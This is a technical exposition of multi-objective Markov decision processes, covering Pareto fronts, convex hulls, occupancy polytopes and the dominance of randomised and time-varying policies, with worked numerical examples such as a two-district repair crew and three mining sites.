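# Pareto fronts, convex hulls and dominated policies in multi-objective sequential decision making

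## Policies, value vectors and utility functions

Multi-objective sequential decision making is the study of problems in which someone makes a series of decisions under uncertainty and cares about more than one aspect of the result. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operator wants to generate power, supply water for irrigation and keep the risk of flooding low. No plan for the dam gates is likely to be best for all three, so planning methods often compute a set of plans and let a person choose. To keep the set manageable, they usually discard a plan if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This rule, known as Pareto dominance, does no harm under many preferences, but under others it removes the plan that the person would have picked.

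### The decision problem and its returns

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The reward at each step is a vector with one number per objective, rather than the single number used in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

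*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a commuter choosing between a taxi that costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and a train that costs 5 and takes 30 minutes on average. As rewards, where more is better, these are (−20, −10) and (−5, −30). To add chance, suppose that the train takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth.

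A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy π from start to end produces one run, and the return vector of that run is the discounted sum of its reward vectors:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return vector is random if the environment or the policy is. For the commuter who always takes the train, it is (−5, −25) with probability 0.8 and (−5, −50) with probability 0.2. The value vector is the expectation of the return vector, V = E[G], which for the train is (−5, −30). *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but some papers also call the expectation the "return". The distinction matters later because two policies can share a value vector and still have very different runs.

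### Which policies are allowed

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) classifies policies by whether they randomise and by what information they use. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation, while a randomised policy picks a probability distribution over actions. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state, though its rule may change from one time step to the next, and it is called stationary if the rule stays the same.

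In a single-objective MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, these distinctions hardly affect the result, because some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal. That guarantee does not hold with several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) adapts an example that White published in 1982, with one state and three actions whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always choosing the third action has the value vector (10, 10). The other two constant policies have values (30, 0) and (0, 30), so neither beats it on both objectives. But a policy that alternates between the first and second actions has a value of about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both. Always choosing the third action is therefore undominated among stationary deterministic policies, but dominated once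 policies may change their action over time.

Randomisation also adds value vectors. A commuter who tosses a fair coin between taxi and train has the value vector (−12.5, −20), which neither option gives. Feinstein and colleagues explain that randomising would be pointless with one objective, because the value of a randomised action is an average of the values of the actions it mixes, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. With several objectives, the average can be a new compromise that nothing else dominates.

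Whether to allow such policies is partly an ethical question. Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object to a random choice between medicines, and they would rule out any reservoir policy that might drain the lake onto the town below, however good its other outcomes. The set of allowed policies is therefore part of the problem statement, and whether a policy is dominated depends on that set.

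### Utility functions and two ways to apply them

A utility function u turns a vector of objective values into one number that measures how much a particular decision maker likes that vector. Three classes of utility function are common.

- A linear utility function is a weighted sum, u(v) = w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.
- A strictly increasing utility function goes up whenever one objective improves and none gets worse.
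- A weakly increasing utility function never goes down when objectives improve, but it may stay flat.

A weighted sum is strictly increasing if all its weights are positive. If one weight is zero, it is only weakly increasing, because the decision maker ignores that objective. The extreme case is a constant function, which is weakly increasing and makes every policy equally good.

Real preferences can be flat over part of an objective's range. In a survey experiment, *Preferences for attributes of oral antipsychotic treatments*, respondents with schizophrenia chose between hypothetical medicines. On average, they did not distinguish between gaining 0, 4 or 7 pounds over six months, but they wanted to avoid gaining 11 pounds. No weighted sum of efficacy and pounds gained fits this pattern, because a weighted sum gives every pound the same weight.

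A utility function alone does not yet rank policies whose outcomes are random. One also has to say whether to average before or after applying it. The criterion of scalarised expected returns (SER) averages first, and the criterion of expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then averages:

SER: u(E[G])

ESR: E[u(G)]

For a linear utility function the order makes no difference, because expectation distributes over a weighted sum:

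u(E[G]) = w₁E[G₁] + … + w_d E[G_d]

= E[w₁G₁ + … + w_d G_d] = E[u(G)]

For other functions it can matter a lot. Suppose the commuter gets a utility of 1 from a journey of at most 30 minutes and 0 from a longer one. The train's average time is exactly 30 minutes, so its utility under SER is 1, the same as the taxi's. Under ESR it is 0.8, because one journey in five is late.

The best action in a state can depend on the accrued reward, which is the reward vector already collected in the run. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a person's utility is the smaller of two reward totals. The person reaches the same state having collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and must choose between a further (4, 4) and a further (0, 5). After (3, 3), the better choice is (4, 4), which makes the smaller total 7 instead of 3. After (5, 0), the better choice is (0, 5), which makes the smaller total 5 instead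 of 4.

If the two histories are equally likely, the policy that uses the accrued reward has the value vector (6, 6). So does a policy that ignores it and chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. The two policies therefore have the same utility under SER, but under ESR the first has utility 6 and the second only 4.75. This agrees with a result that Feinstein and colleagues take from earlier work, that history-dependent policies add no new Pareto-optimal value vectors once Markov policies may randomise. The result applies only to value vectors, not to what happens within individual runs.

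### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

A policy π Pareto-dominates a policy π′ if its value vector is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vⱼ(π) > Vⱼ(π′) for some objective j.

The commuter could also take a bus that costs 6 and takes 40 minutes on average. Its value vector is (−6, −40), so the train, at (−5, −30), dominates it. Neither the train nor the taxi dominates the other, since one is cheaper and the other is faster. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, in which many pairs of policies cannot be ranked without a preference between objectives.

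The Pareto front is the set of policies that no allowed policy Pareto-dominates. Many authors use the same name for the value vectors of those policies. If the taxi, the train and the bus are the only allowed policies, the front consists of the taxi and the train. The convex hull is a narrower set containing only the policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives.

The definition of the Pareto front doesn't include a utility function and uses only expected values. It therefore doesn't distinguish a perfectly punctual bus from an unreliable one with the same expected values.

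### Planning first, choosing later

If the utility function is known in advance, a planner can look for the single policy that maximises it, but often the function is not known. Roijers and colleagues describe a decision-support scenario in which an algorithm computes a set of policies, and users inspect the set and pick one before anyone carries it out. In their example, a new train line could make a transport system more efficient but would spoil a beautiful view. The designer may be unable to put a number on the view, and if the designer is a committee, its members may disagree about the number. Rădulescu and colleagues make the same case for the treatment of a serious illness, where a patient would find it very hard to state in advance every trade-off between the chance of a cure and the side effects.

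Roijers and colleagues argue that asking people for weights before planning starts makes them weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which tends to be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues also worry about who ends up deciding, because an engineer who tunes a single reward function until the behaviour looks acceptable is guessing at the preferences of, say, a government. The engineer also sees only the few policies that the tuning produced. Even so, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, describe choosing weights by trial and error as nearly universal among expert practitioners.

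A set of policies is useful only if a person can understand it, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states. With m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ deterministic stationary policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses test problems with at most eight states and seven actions, and a problem of that maximum size has 7⁸ = 5,764,801 such policies. Keeping only the Pareto front may not reduce the set enough. According to *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017), most non-trivial models have far too many Pareto-optimal policies to compute them all, and there can be infinitely many if policies may change over time.

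Cutting the set too far can remove the policy a decision maker would prefer. *Pareto Set Learning for Neural Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2022), which deals with problems such as planning a tour under several objectives, observes that decision makers can only select from the small set a method returns, and that this set often lacks the solution they would prefer. The loss is the difference in utility between the best allowed policy and the best policy in the set. Decision makers will find this loss hard to notice because they never see the missing policy.

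A policy is possibly optimal if it is best for at least one utility function in the class under consideration. A coverage set is a set of possibly optimal policies that contains a best policy for every function in the class. Smaller coverage sets are preferable, and a coverage set can be much smaller than the set of all possibly optimal policies because it needs only one of several equally good policies.

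Small sets of policies can work well when the class of utility functions is narrow. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) considers a family of utility functions that runs from the plain average of the objectives to the value of the worst one. In three test environments, sets of at most ten policies came close to the best achievable utility across the family. Relying on such a set requires knowing that the decision maker's preferences belong to the family.

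Mone and colleagues point out that decision makers typically see only the policies' value vectors. In their test case, a submarine trades a treasure's worth against the time needed to reach it, and there are treasures on both sides of the map. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side lies in another country's waters, the direction may be the most important fact about a policy, but the value vector does not include it.

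### Two traditions

Researchers who take the axiomatic approach assume that the solution set is the Pareto front, then compute or approximate it. In the utility-based approach, which Roijers and colleagues set out and Hayes and colleagues turned into a practical procedure, the planner first collects what is known about the users' utility and decides which types of policy to allow. The planner uses this information to derive a sufficient set of policies, then chooses an algorithm to compute it and designs a way for users to select from it.

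The utility-based approach can give a different answer from simply taking the Pareto front as the solution. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company whose objectives are the quantities of several minerals, each sold by the kilo at a price that changes daily. The company's utility is always a weighted sum of these quantities, with the prices as weights, so it needs only policies that are optimal for some weighted sum. It can ignore all others, even those on the Pareto front. The survey *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023) likewise notes that the full Pareto set may be excessive when more is known about the decision makers. When the Pareto front is the right solution, the utility-based approach gives a reason for using it.

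The utility-based tradition assumes that a utility function lies behind every choice, if only implicitly in the user's head. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, notes that some preferences have no such function. The best-known example is a lexicographic order, in which one objective, such as safety, always comes first and the others only break ties. Rodriguez-Soto also proves that for some finite MOMDPs and some strictly increasing utility functions no optimal policy exists under SER, which leaves a coverage set with nothing to contain. These are real gaps in the theory, but they seem a weak reason for returning to the Pareto front as an axiom, because the front also relies on assumptions about preferences. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, stress that the front belongs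 to the SER criterion, since it compares only expected returns. Discarding every policy outside it therefore assumes something about how the eventual user values outcomes.

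## The shape of the achievable set when policies may randomise

The achievable set is the set of all value vectors that the allowed policies can produce. If an MOMDP has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, and policies may randomise, this set has flat sides and finitely many corners, and every corner is the value vector of a policy that does not randomise.

### Counting visits

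To work out a policy's value vector, it is enough to know how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's occupancy measure μ holds these numbers, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

μ(s, a) = Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

If r(s, a) is the expected reward vector for taking action a in state s, the value vector is a sum over all states and actions:

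V = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

The rewards do not depend on the policy, so V is a linear function of μ. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore averages their value vectors.

The entries of μ cannot take just any values, because the process has to enter a state before it can act there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the exact condition. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

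The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′. The right side adds the probability p₀(s′) of starting there to the discounted number of arrivals. The occupancy measures that policies can produce are exactly the nonnegative solutions of these equations.

Given a μ that satisfies the equations, a planner can read off a stationary policy that produces it. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability

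π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b)

and if the process never visits s, any action will do. So history-dependent policies add no new value vectors once stationary policies may randomise. In White's one-state example, a stationary policy reaches the same vector as the alternating policy by taking the first action with probability 10/19 at every step and the second action otherwise.

### Why the corners are deterministic

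The entries of μ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the set of occupancy measures is bounded. A bounded set described by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a convex polygon. Its vertices are the points that do not lie between two other points of the set.

There is one flow equation per state, so by a standard fact of linear programming, a vertex of the occupancy polytope has at most n positive entries when there are n states. If the process has a positive probability of starting in each state, every state has at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one. The policy at a vertex therefore always takes the same action in a given state, which makes it deterministic and stationary. Conversely, every deterministic stationary policy gives a vertex.

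Since V is a linear function of μ, the achievable set is also a convex polytope, and each of its vertices comes from a deterministic stationary policy. Unlike for μ, not every such policy gives a vertex, because V has fewer components than μ and the map between them can place a deterministic policy's value vector in the interior of the achievable set. If only deterministic policies are allowed, only separate points of the polytope remain.

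The argument depends on all objectives sharing the same transition probabilities, as they do in a MOMDP. Grand-Clément gives an example where they don't, with γ = 1/2 and two objectives that are the returns under two rival models of the environment. Under model 1, the first action secures a return of 1 and the second changes nothing. Under model 2, the second action secures a return of 4 and the first changes nothing. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability x has the value vector (2x/(1 + x), 8(1 − x)/(2 − x)), so the stationary policies trace a curve instead of filling a polygon.

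Trying the first action and then the second gives (1, 2), and the opposite order gives (1/2, 4). Every stationary policy is dominated by one of these two policies or by a mixture of them. A planner who treats scenarios as objectives therefore cannot restrict the search to stationary policies.

### A repair crew in two districts

Suppose a repair crew covers two districts, north and south. Each day it either works where it is or moves to the other district. A day's work earns (4, 0) in the north and (0, 4) in the south, and a day of moving earns nothing. The crew is equally likely to start in either district, and γ = 1/2 keeps the numbers simple. There are four deterministic stationary policies:

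| In the north | In the south | Discounted visits to north | Discounted visits to south | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 | 1 | (4, 4) |
| work | move | 1.5 | 0.5 | (6, 0) |
| move | work | 0.5 | 1.5 | (0, 6) |
| move | move | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

Under the second policy, a crew that starts in the north earns 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 on the first objective. If it starts in the south, it loses a day to moving and earns 2 + 1 + … = 4, so the average is 6.

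The flow equations give the rest of the achievable set. Write x for μ(north, work) and y for μ(south, work). Solving the two equations for the entries that involve moving, and requiring those entries not to be negative, gives 2x + y ≤ 3 and x + 2y ≤ 3. Since V₁ = 4x and V₂ = 4y, the achievable set is

2V₁ + V₂ ≤ 12, V₁ + 2V₂ ≤ 12, V₁ ≥ 0, V₂ ≥ 0

This is a quadrilateral whose corners are the four vectors in the table. The Pareto front consists of two of its sides, running from (0, 6) to (4, 4) and on to (6, 0).

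The crew can reach points between the corners in two ways. Under a mixture policy, it tosses a coin before the run and follows the chosen deterministic policy to the end. A fair coin between "always work" and "work in the north, move out of the south" gives the midpoint of their vectors, (5, 2). Under a stationary randomised policy, the crew tosses a coin on every visit to the south to decide whether to work or move. A fair coin then gives (16/3, 4/3), because leaving more often reduces the crew's time in the south. To reach (5, 2) this way, the crew has to move with probability 1/3.

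Both methods stay on the straight line between the two vectors because the two policies differ in only one state. This no longer holds when policies differ in both states. Tossing a fair coin before the run to choose between the policies worth (6, 0) and (0, 6) gives (3, 3) on average. If the crew instead tosses the coin every day, it spends half its days moving and gets only (2, 2).

### Which parts of the boundary belong to the front

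The Pareto front lies on the boundary of the achievable set. A small step from any interior point can improve every objective without leaving the set, so some policy dominates that point. But the boundary usually also contains dominated points. In the crew example, the side from (0, 0) to (6, 0) is on the boundary, and every point on it except (6, 0) is dominated.

We can tell the two kinds of side apart by their normals. A face of a polytope is the set of points that maximise some weighted sum w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d over the polytope. The weight vector w is an outward normal of the face. Faces of dimension 0 are vertices, faces of dimension 1 are edges, and faces of dimension one less than the polytope's are facets.

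If all the weights are strictly positive, no point on the face is dominated, because a dominating vector would have a larger weighted sum. This argument fails if a weight is zero. For example, the right-hand side of a square has the normal (1, 0), so all points on that side tie on the first objective, and the top one dominates the rest. In the crew example, the two sides on the front have the normals (2, 1) and (1, 2), while the others have (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

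The converse also holds for polytopes, and Grand-Clément proves it with linear programming duality. Let v be an undominated vector. It is the only achievable vector at least as high as v on every objective, so it maximises the sum of objectives subject to that requirement. Duality replaces the requirement on each objective i with an extra weight λᵢ ≥ 0, so v maximises a weighted sum over the whole achievable set, with strictly positive weights 1 + λᵢ. Applying this to a point in the middle of a face shows that a face lies on the front exactly when it has a strictly positive normal.

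The equivalence depends on the set having flat sides. On the unit disc centred at the origin, the point (1, 0) is undominated, but the only weights that select it are proportional to (1, 0), which give the second objective no weight. Li, Ju and Shroff state the equivalence for arbitrary sets in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, but the disc is a counterexample. Their results still hold because they need the equivalence only for polytopes.

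With three or more objectives, an edge can be on the front even though none of the facets that contain it are. Suppose the first two objectives compete, with v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1, and the third can reach its maximum of 1 whatever the values of the other two. If no objective can be negative, the achievable set is a prism, and its front is the single edge where v₁ + v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 1. The two facets that meet there have normals (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Neither is strictly positive, but their sum, (1, 1, 1), is and is also a normal of the edge. To test whether a face where several facets meet is on the front, one therefore has to check whether some non-negative combination of their normals is positive in every component. A small linear programme can check this by maximising the smallest component.

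### Walking along the front

As the number of states grows, there are soon too many deterministic policies to list them all and compute their convex hull. Li, Ju and Shroff found a way to avoid listing them. They proved that the two policies at the ends of any edge of the achievable set almost surely take different actions in only one state. The theorem assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

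The crew example suggests why. Every point on an edge must come from a policy that mixes the two end policies, including by mixing them afresh at each step. The value vectors of these mixtures form a straight line if the two policies differ in one state, but if they differ in more, the vectors almost always form a curve, like the one through (2, 2), which cannot be an edge.

"Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero when the transition probabilities and rewards come from a continuous distribution. Exceptions are easy to build by hand. Suppose a run visits two states equally often under every policy, and each state offers a choice between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). All the value vectors then lie on one line segment, and the policies at its ends differ in both states. Textbook problems with round numbers and symmetrical states may well contain such ties.

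The theorem turns the search for the front into a walk from vertex to vertex. The algorithm starts by choosing any strictly positive weights and solving the resulting single-objective problem, which gives a deterministic policy on the front. It places this policy in a queue and repeats three steps until the queue is empty:

1. Take a policy from the queue and evaluate all policies that differ from it in one state. With n states and m actions there are n(m − 1) of these neighbours. Discard any neighbour that another neighbour dominates.
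2. Compute the convex hull of the policy's value vector and those of the remaining neighbours, and keep only the faces that meet at the policy itself.
3. Test the normals of these faces, starting with the facets. If a face has a strictly positive normal, add it to the front and put its new vertices in the queue. If it fails, test its own lower-dimensional faces, down to single edges.

For the crew, equal weights lead to "always work", at (4, 4). Its two neighbours are worth (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the edges to them have the normals (2, 1) and (1, 2), so both edges are on the front. From (6, 0), the neighbours are (4, 4) and (0, 0). The algorithm discards (0, 0), which leaves only the edge it has already found. The same happens at (0, 6), and the search ends.

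The walk can find the whole front only if the front's edges connect all its vertices. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that each vertex has at least one edge on the front, provided the front has more than one vertex. This alone doesn't rule out two separate groups of vertices, but we can rule them out by varying the weights. Any two vertices on the front are each optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. If we shift the weights gradually from the first set to the second, they stay positive, so the best vertices along the way are all on the front. Whenever the best vertex changes, the old and new ones tie, so they share a face of the front and its edges connect them.

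In tests with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, the algorithm found every face of the true front. The comparison method evaluated all deterministic policies, and its running time rose steeply. With eight states, going from five to seven actions multiplies the number of deterministic policies by almost 15, while the number of neighbours per policy rises only from 32 to 48.

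Li, Ju and Shroff also compared their method with optimistic linear support (OLS), an older algorithm that repeatedly picks the weights with the most room for improvement and solves a single-objective problem for them. OLS finds the vertices of the front but not its faces. With four objectives, both methods were quick on the smallest problems, but the running time of OLS grew much faster as states and actions were added. Their method was also faster on every grid world they tried, all with at most 20 cells. They report the times only in charts, with axes up to 10,000 seconds for the first comparison and 30,000 for the grid worlds.

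Compared with OLS, the new algorithm probably saves more computation in the geometry than in the planning. OLS maintains one global structure that grows with the number of vertices, while the new search builds only a small hull around each vertex. The new algorithm plans only once, but it has to evaluate every neighbour of every vertex. Li, Ju and Shroff estimate that this takes on the order of n⁴m operations per vertex, against n⁴m + n³m² for solving one single-objective problem. The two are similar unless there are many more actions than states.

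Either way, the amount of computation depends on how many vertices the front has. The published version of the paper includes larger problems with three objectives, 10 to 50 states and 10 to 20 actions. The number of vertices grew roughly in proportion to n³m, and the chart of the results stops at 4,000. A problem with 50 states and 20 actions has about 10⁶⁵ deterministic policies, so nearly all of them are irrelevant to the front. All of this assumes the planner knows the transition probabilities and rewards exactly. If it has to estimate them, errors in evaluating the policies can shift the computed front away from the true one.

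### Long-run averages

Some problems have no natural discount factor, such as keeping a communication system running well indefinitely. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, derive a similar geometry for minimising average costs per step. Their occupancy measure gives the long-run share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1, and the flow into each state equals the flow out of it.

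They assume that, under every stationary policy, the process eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. The repair crew example violates this condition because a crew that always works never leaves its starting district. When the condition holds, the achievable set is again a convex polytope whose vertices come from deterministic policies. The policies at adjacent vertices of the occupancy polytope always differ in exactly one state, not just almost surely. With d objectives, a mixture of at most d deterministic policies can reach any point on the front, including points inside a face, where a nonlinear utility function may have its optimum.

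Luo and Pappas also give a formula for reaching a chosen point on an edge. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies at its ends, and let ν₁ and ν₂ be the shares of time they spend in the one state where they differ. To put weight b on the first policy's vector and 1 − b on the second's, the planner should follow π₁ in that state with probability

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

The same formula works for discounted visits. In the crew example, "always work" makes 1 discounted visit to the south, and its neighbour makes 0.5. For b = 1/2, the formula gives α = 2/3, so the crew should work with probability 2/3 and move with probability 1/3, as before.

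One case study is a sensor that reports on a physical system over an unreliable channel. The two objectives to minimise are the average estimation error and the average transmission rate. Every vertex of the front is a threshold policy, which transmits once enough time has passed since the last successful update. Moving along the front therefore requires only evaluating the next threshold up or down, without planning. At a vertex, a range of normals can select the same policy. In one setting, where 30% of transmissions succeed, a single threshold is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1.

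However, they are wrong to claim, in part (f) of their second theorem, that the edge between two adjacent Pareto-optimal vertices always lies on the front. A counterexample is a problem with one state and three actions worth (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), where both values are to be maximised. None of the three dominates another, and the achievable set is a triangle, so every pair of vertices is adjacent. But the midpoint of the edge from (0, 2) to (2, 0) is (1, 1), which (1.5, 1.5) dominates. This edge fails the test because its outward normal is (−1, −1). Subtracting each value from 2 gives a counterexample with costs.

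The proof relies on the preceding part of the theorem, which provides strictly positive weights for at least one edge at each Pareto-optimal vertex, but not for every edge between two such vertices. A program that joined all adjacent Pareto-optimal vertices would therefore add dominated policies to the front. With two objectives, it is enough to sort the front's vertices by the first objective and join each one to the next. The sensor study moves through its thresholds in order, so the error does not seem to affect it. With three or more objectives there is no such ordering, so each edge or larger face must be tested separately for a strictly positive normal.

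## Weighted sums, the convex hull and the policies they miss

A simple way to compute a set of compromise policies is to choose weights for the objectives, find the policy with the highest weighted sum, and repeat with other weights. Grand-Clément describes linear functions as by far the most popular choice for combining the objectives of a MOMDP. They are popular because weighting each reward vector turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which any standard single-objective method can solve. But a policy can be Pareto-optimal without being best for any weights, and this method will never find such a policy.

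### The last point a moving line touches

In a variant of the mining example, Roijers and colleagues let the company send its equipment to one of three sites. The first site has only one mineral, the second has only the other, and the third has some of both. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. In a similar case, suppose that the three possible actions always yield (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) tonnes of the two minerals. None of these vectors dominates another, so all three actions are Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies.

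Let w be the weight on the first mineral and 1 − w the weight on the second. If we plot the three vectors in a plane, all points with the same weighted sum c lie on a straight line:

w v₁ + (1 − w) v₂ = c

Raising c moves the line up and to the right without turning it, and the last of the three points it touches has the highest weighted sum. Changing the weights tilts the line.

At equal weights, the line passes (4, 4) when c = 4 and reaches the two outer points together when c = 5. Tilting it doesn't help (4, 4), because the three scores for a general w are

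- 9 − 8w for (1, 9)
- 4 for (4, 4)
- 1 + 8w for (9, 1)

The two outer scores average 5 for every w, so at least one is always 5 or more. An owner who strictly prefers the middle site must therefore have a nonlinear utility function.

If the middle site yielded equal amounts of both minerals, it would need at least 5 tonnes of each for any weights to select it. At (5, 5) it would tie with the others when w = 1/2. At (5.1, 5.1) it would be the best site, but only for w between 0.4875 and 0.5125. A search that tries only a few weights can therefore miss even policies that some weights select.

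### The convex hull and the convex coverage set

The convex hull, as a solution set, consists of the policies that are best for some weights:

CH(Π) = {π in Π : for some w, w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every π′ in Π}

Here Π is the set of allowed policies. A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. In the mining example with deterministic policies, the hull and the coverage set both consist of the two outer sites. If the middle site yielded (5, 5), it would belong to the hull, but a coverage set could omit it because another site is equally good at the only weights for which the middle site is best.

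The convex hull and the convex coverage set differ more when policies may randomise. Every random choice between the two outer sites has a weighted sum of 5 at w = 1/2, so the hull contains infinitely many policies. The two outer sites alone still form a convex coverage set.

Papers differ in the weights they allow, and this affects which policies are in the hull. Roijers and colleagues require every weight to be positive, which keeps dominated policies out of the hull.

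Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define weighted sums for any nonzero weight vector, including vectors with negative entries. With a weight of −1/2 on each mineral, the three sites score −5, −4 and −5. The middle site has the highest score because (4, 4) is a corner of the triangle formed by the three points, which is their convex hull in the geometric sense. But negative weights mean that the owner wants less of both minerals, and Lu and colleagues return to non-negative weights for their results on Pareto optimality.

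### Tossing a coin before the run

*Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009) studies mixture policies, which pick one of several base policies at random before each run. In the mining example, a fair coin toss between the outer sites has the value vector (5, 5), which dominates the middle site's (4, 4). The middle site is therefore Pareto-optimal among deterministic choices but dominated if the company may toss a coin.

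In any finite MOMDP with discounted rewards, each corner of the achievable set is the value vector of a deterministic stationary policy. As Roijers and colleagues point out, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set can therefore produce every value vector on the Pareto front.

The planner must choose base policies so that the line between their vectors lies on the front. In the repair crew example, mixing the policies worth (6, 0) and (0, 6) equally gives (3, 3), which is worse than the (4, 4) from always working.

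Roijers and colleagues conclude that a full Pareto front is needed only if the utility function may be nonlinear and the policies must be deterministic. In all other cases a convex coverage set is enough. Their argument uses value vectors, so it applies to decision makers who judge a policy by its average returns.

Such a decision maker can gain a lot from randomising. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for concave welfare functions, which favour balanced outcomes. Suppose the mining company's owner gives a weight of 2/3 to whichever mineral has the lower average yield and 1/3 to the other. The outer sites then score 3.67 each and the middle site scores 4, which makes it the best deterministic choice, but the coin toss scores 5.

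However, no single run of this mixture yields (5, 5). A company that moves its equipment only once will get either (1, 9) or (9, 1), so (4, 4) can still be the best choice for an owner who judges each run separately.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with random outcomes in which choosing between two policies with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 has an average return of (0.9025, −13.225). This is better on both objectives than a third, deterministic policy. But the paper warns that behaviour that varies so widely between runs may be unsuitable, and that many users may prefer the deterministic policy's consistency. Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that randomised policies are hard to predict and complicate quality assurance. They use randomised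 policies during training but deterministic ones for evaluation.

### Changing the action over time

A policy like (4, 4) can still be dominated when randomised policies are excluded. In a one-state example that Roijers and colleagues adapted from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), alternating between two actions can dominate always taking a third, even if no constant policy does.

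The same happens with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards per step of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Always taking the same action gives (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). Alternating between the first two actions, starting with the first, gives

V₁ = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

V₂ = 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

This policy beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Unlike a mixture policy, it produces the same return in every run, so someone who judges each run separately would prefer it too.

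Other schedules produce other compromises. Taking the first action for six steps, the second for five, the first once more, and the second from then on gives about (4.999, 5.001). Schedules of these two actions can reach every point on the line segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The same is true for any discount factor of at least 1/2, although the endpoints change with the discount factor.

Whether a schedule can dominate the third action depends on the discount factor γ. Strict alternation does so if γ is at least 2/3. Taking the first action once and the second from then on gives (1, γ/(1 − γ)), which dominates the third action for any γ from 0.4 to 0.6. Below 0.4, no deterministic policy dominates it, because one objective gets no reward on the first step and later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for it. Tossing a fair coin once to choose between always taking the first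 action and always taking the second dominates the third action at every discount factor.

Allowing schedules makes planning harder. In a single-objective problem, a planner can find an optimal policy by choosing the highest-valued action in each state. Roijers and colleagues point out that this does not work for policies that change over time unless the values also depend on time. The number of policies can also grow enormously. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) shows that the solution set is exponentially large or infinite in the vast majority of interesting cases, and proposes approximating it by limiting numerical precision.

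Algorithms can also learn non-stationary policies, which change over time. Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) tested two such algorithms in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, and both performed substantially better than stationary deterministic policies.

Schedules add nothing to the front once policies can randomise, but only if all objectives have the same discount factor. Li and Czarnecki (2019) mention this condition in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* when they cite a 2006 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues. In the one-state process, for example, if the first objective has a discount factor of 0.5 and the second 0.9, the first two constant policies are worth (2, 0) and (0, 10), and tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between them gives (1, 5). Taking the first action once and the second from then on gives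 (1, 9), because it collects the first objective's reward before discounting shrinks it.

### Why solvers return corners

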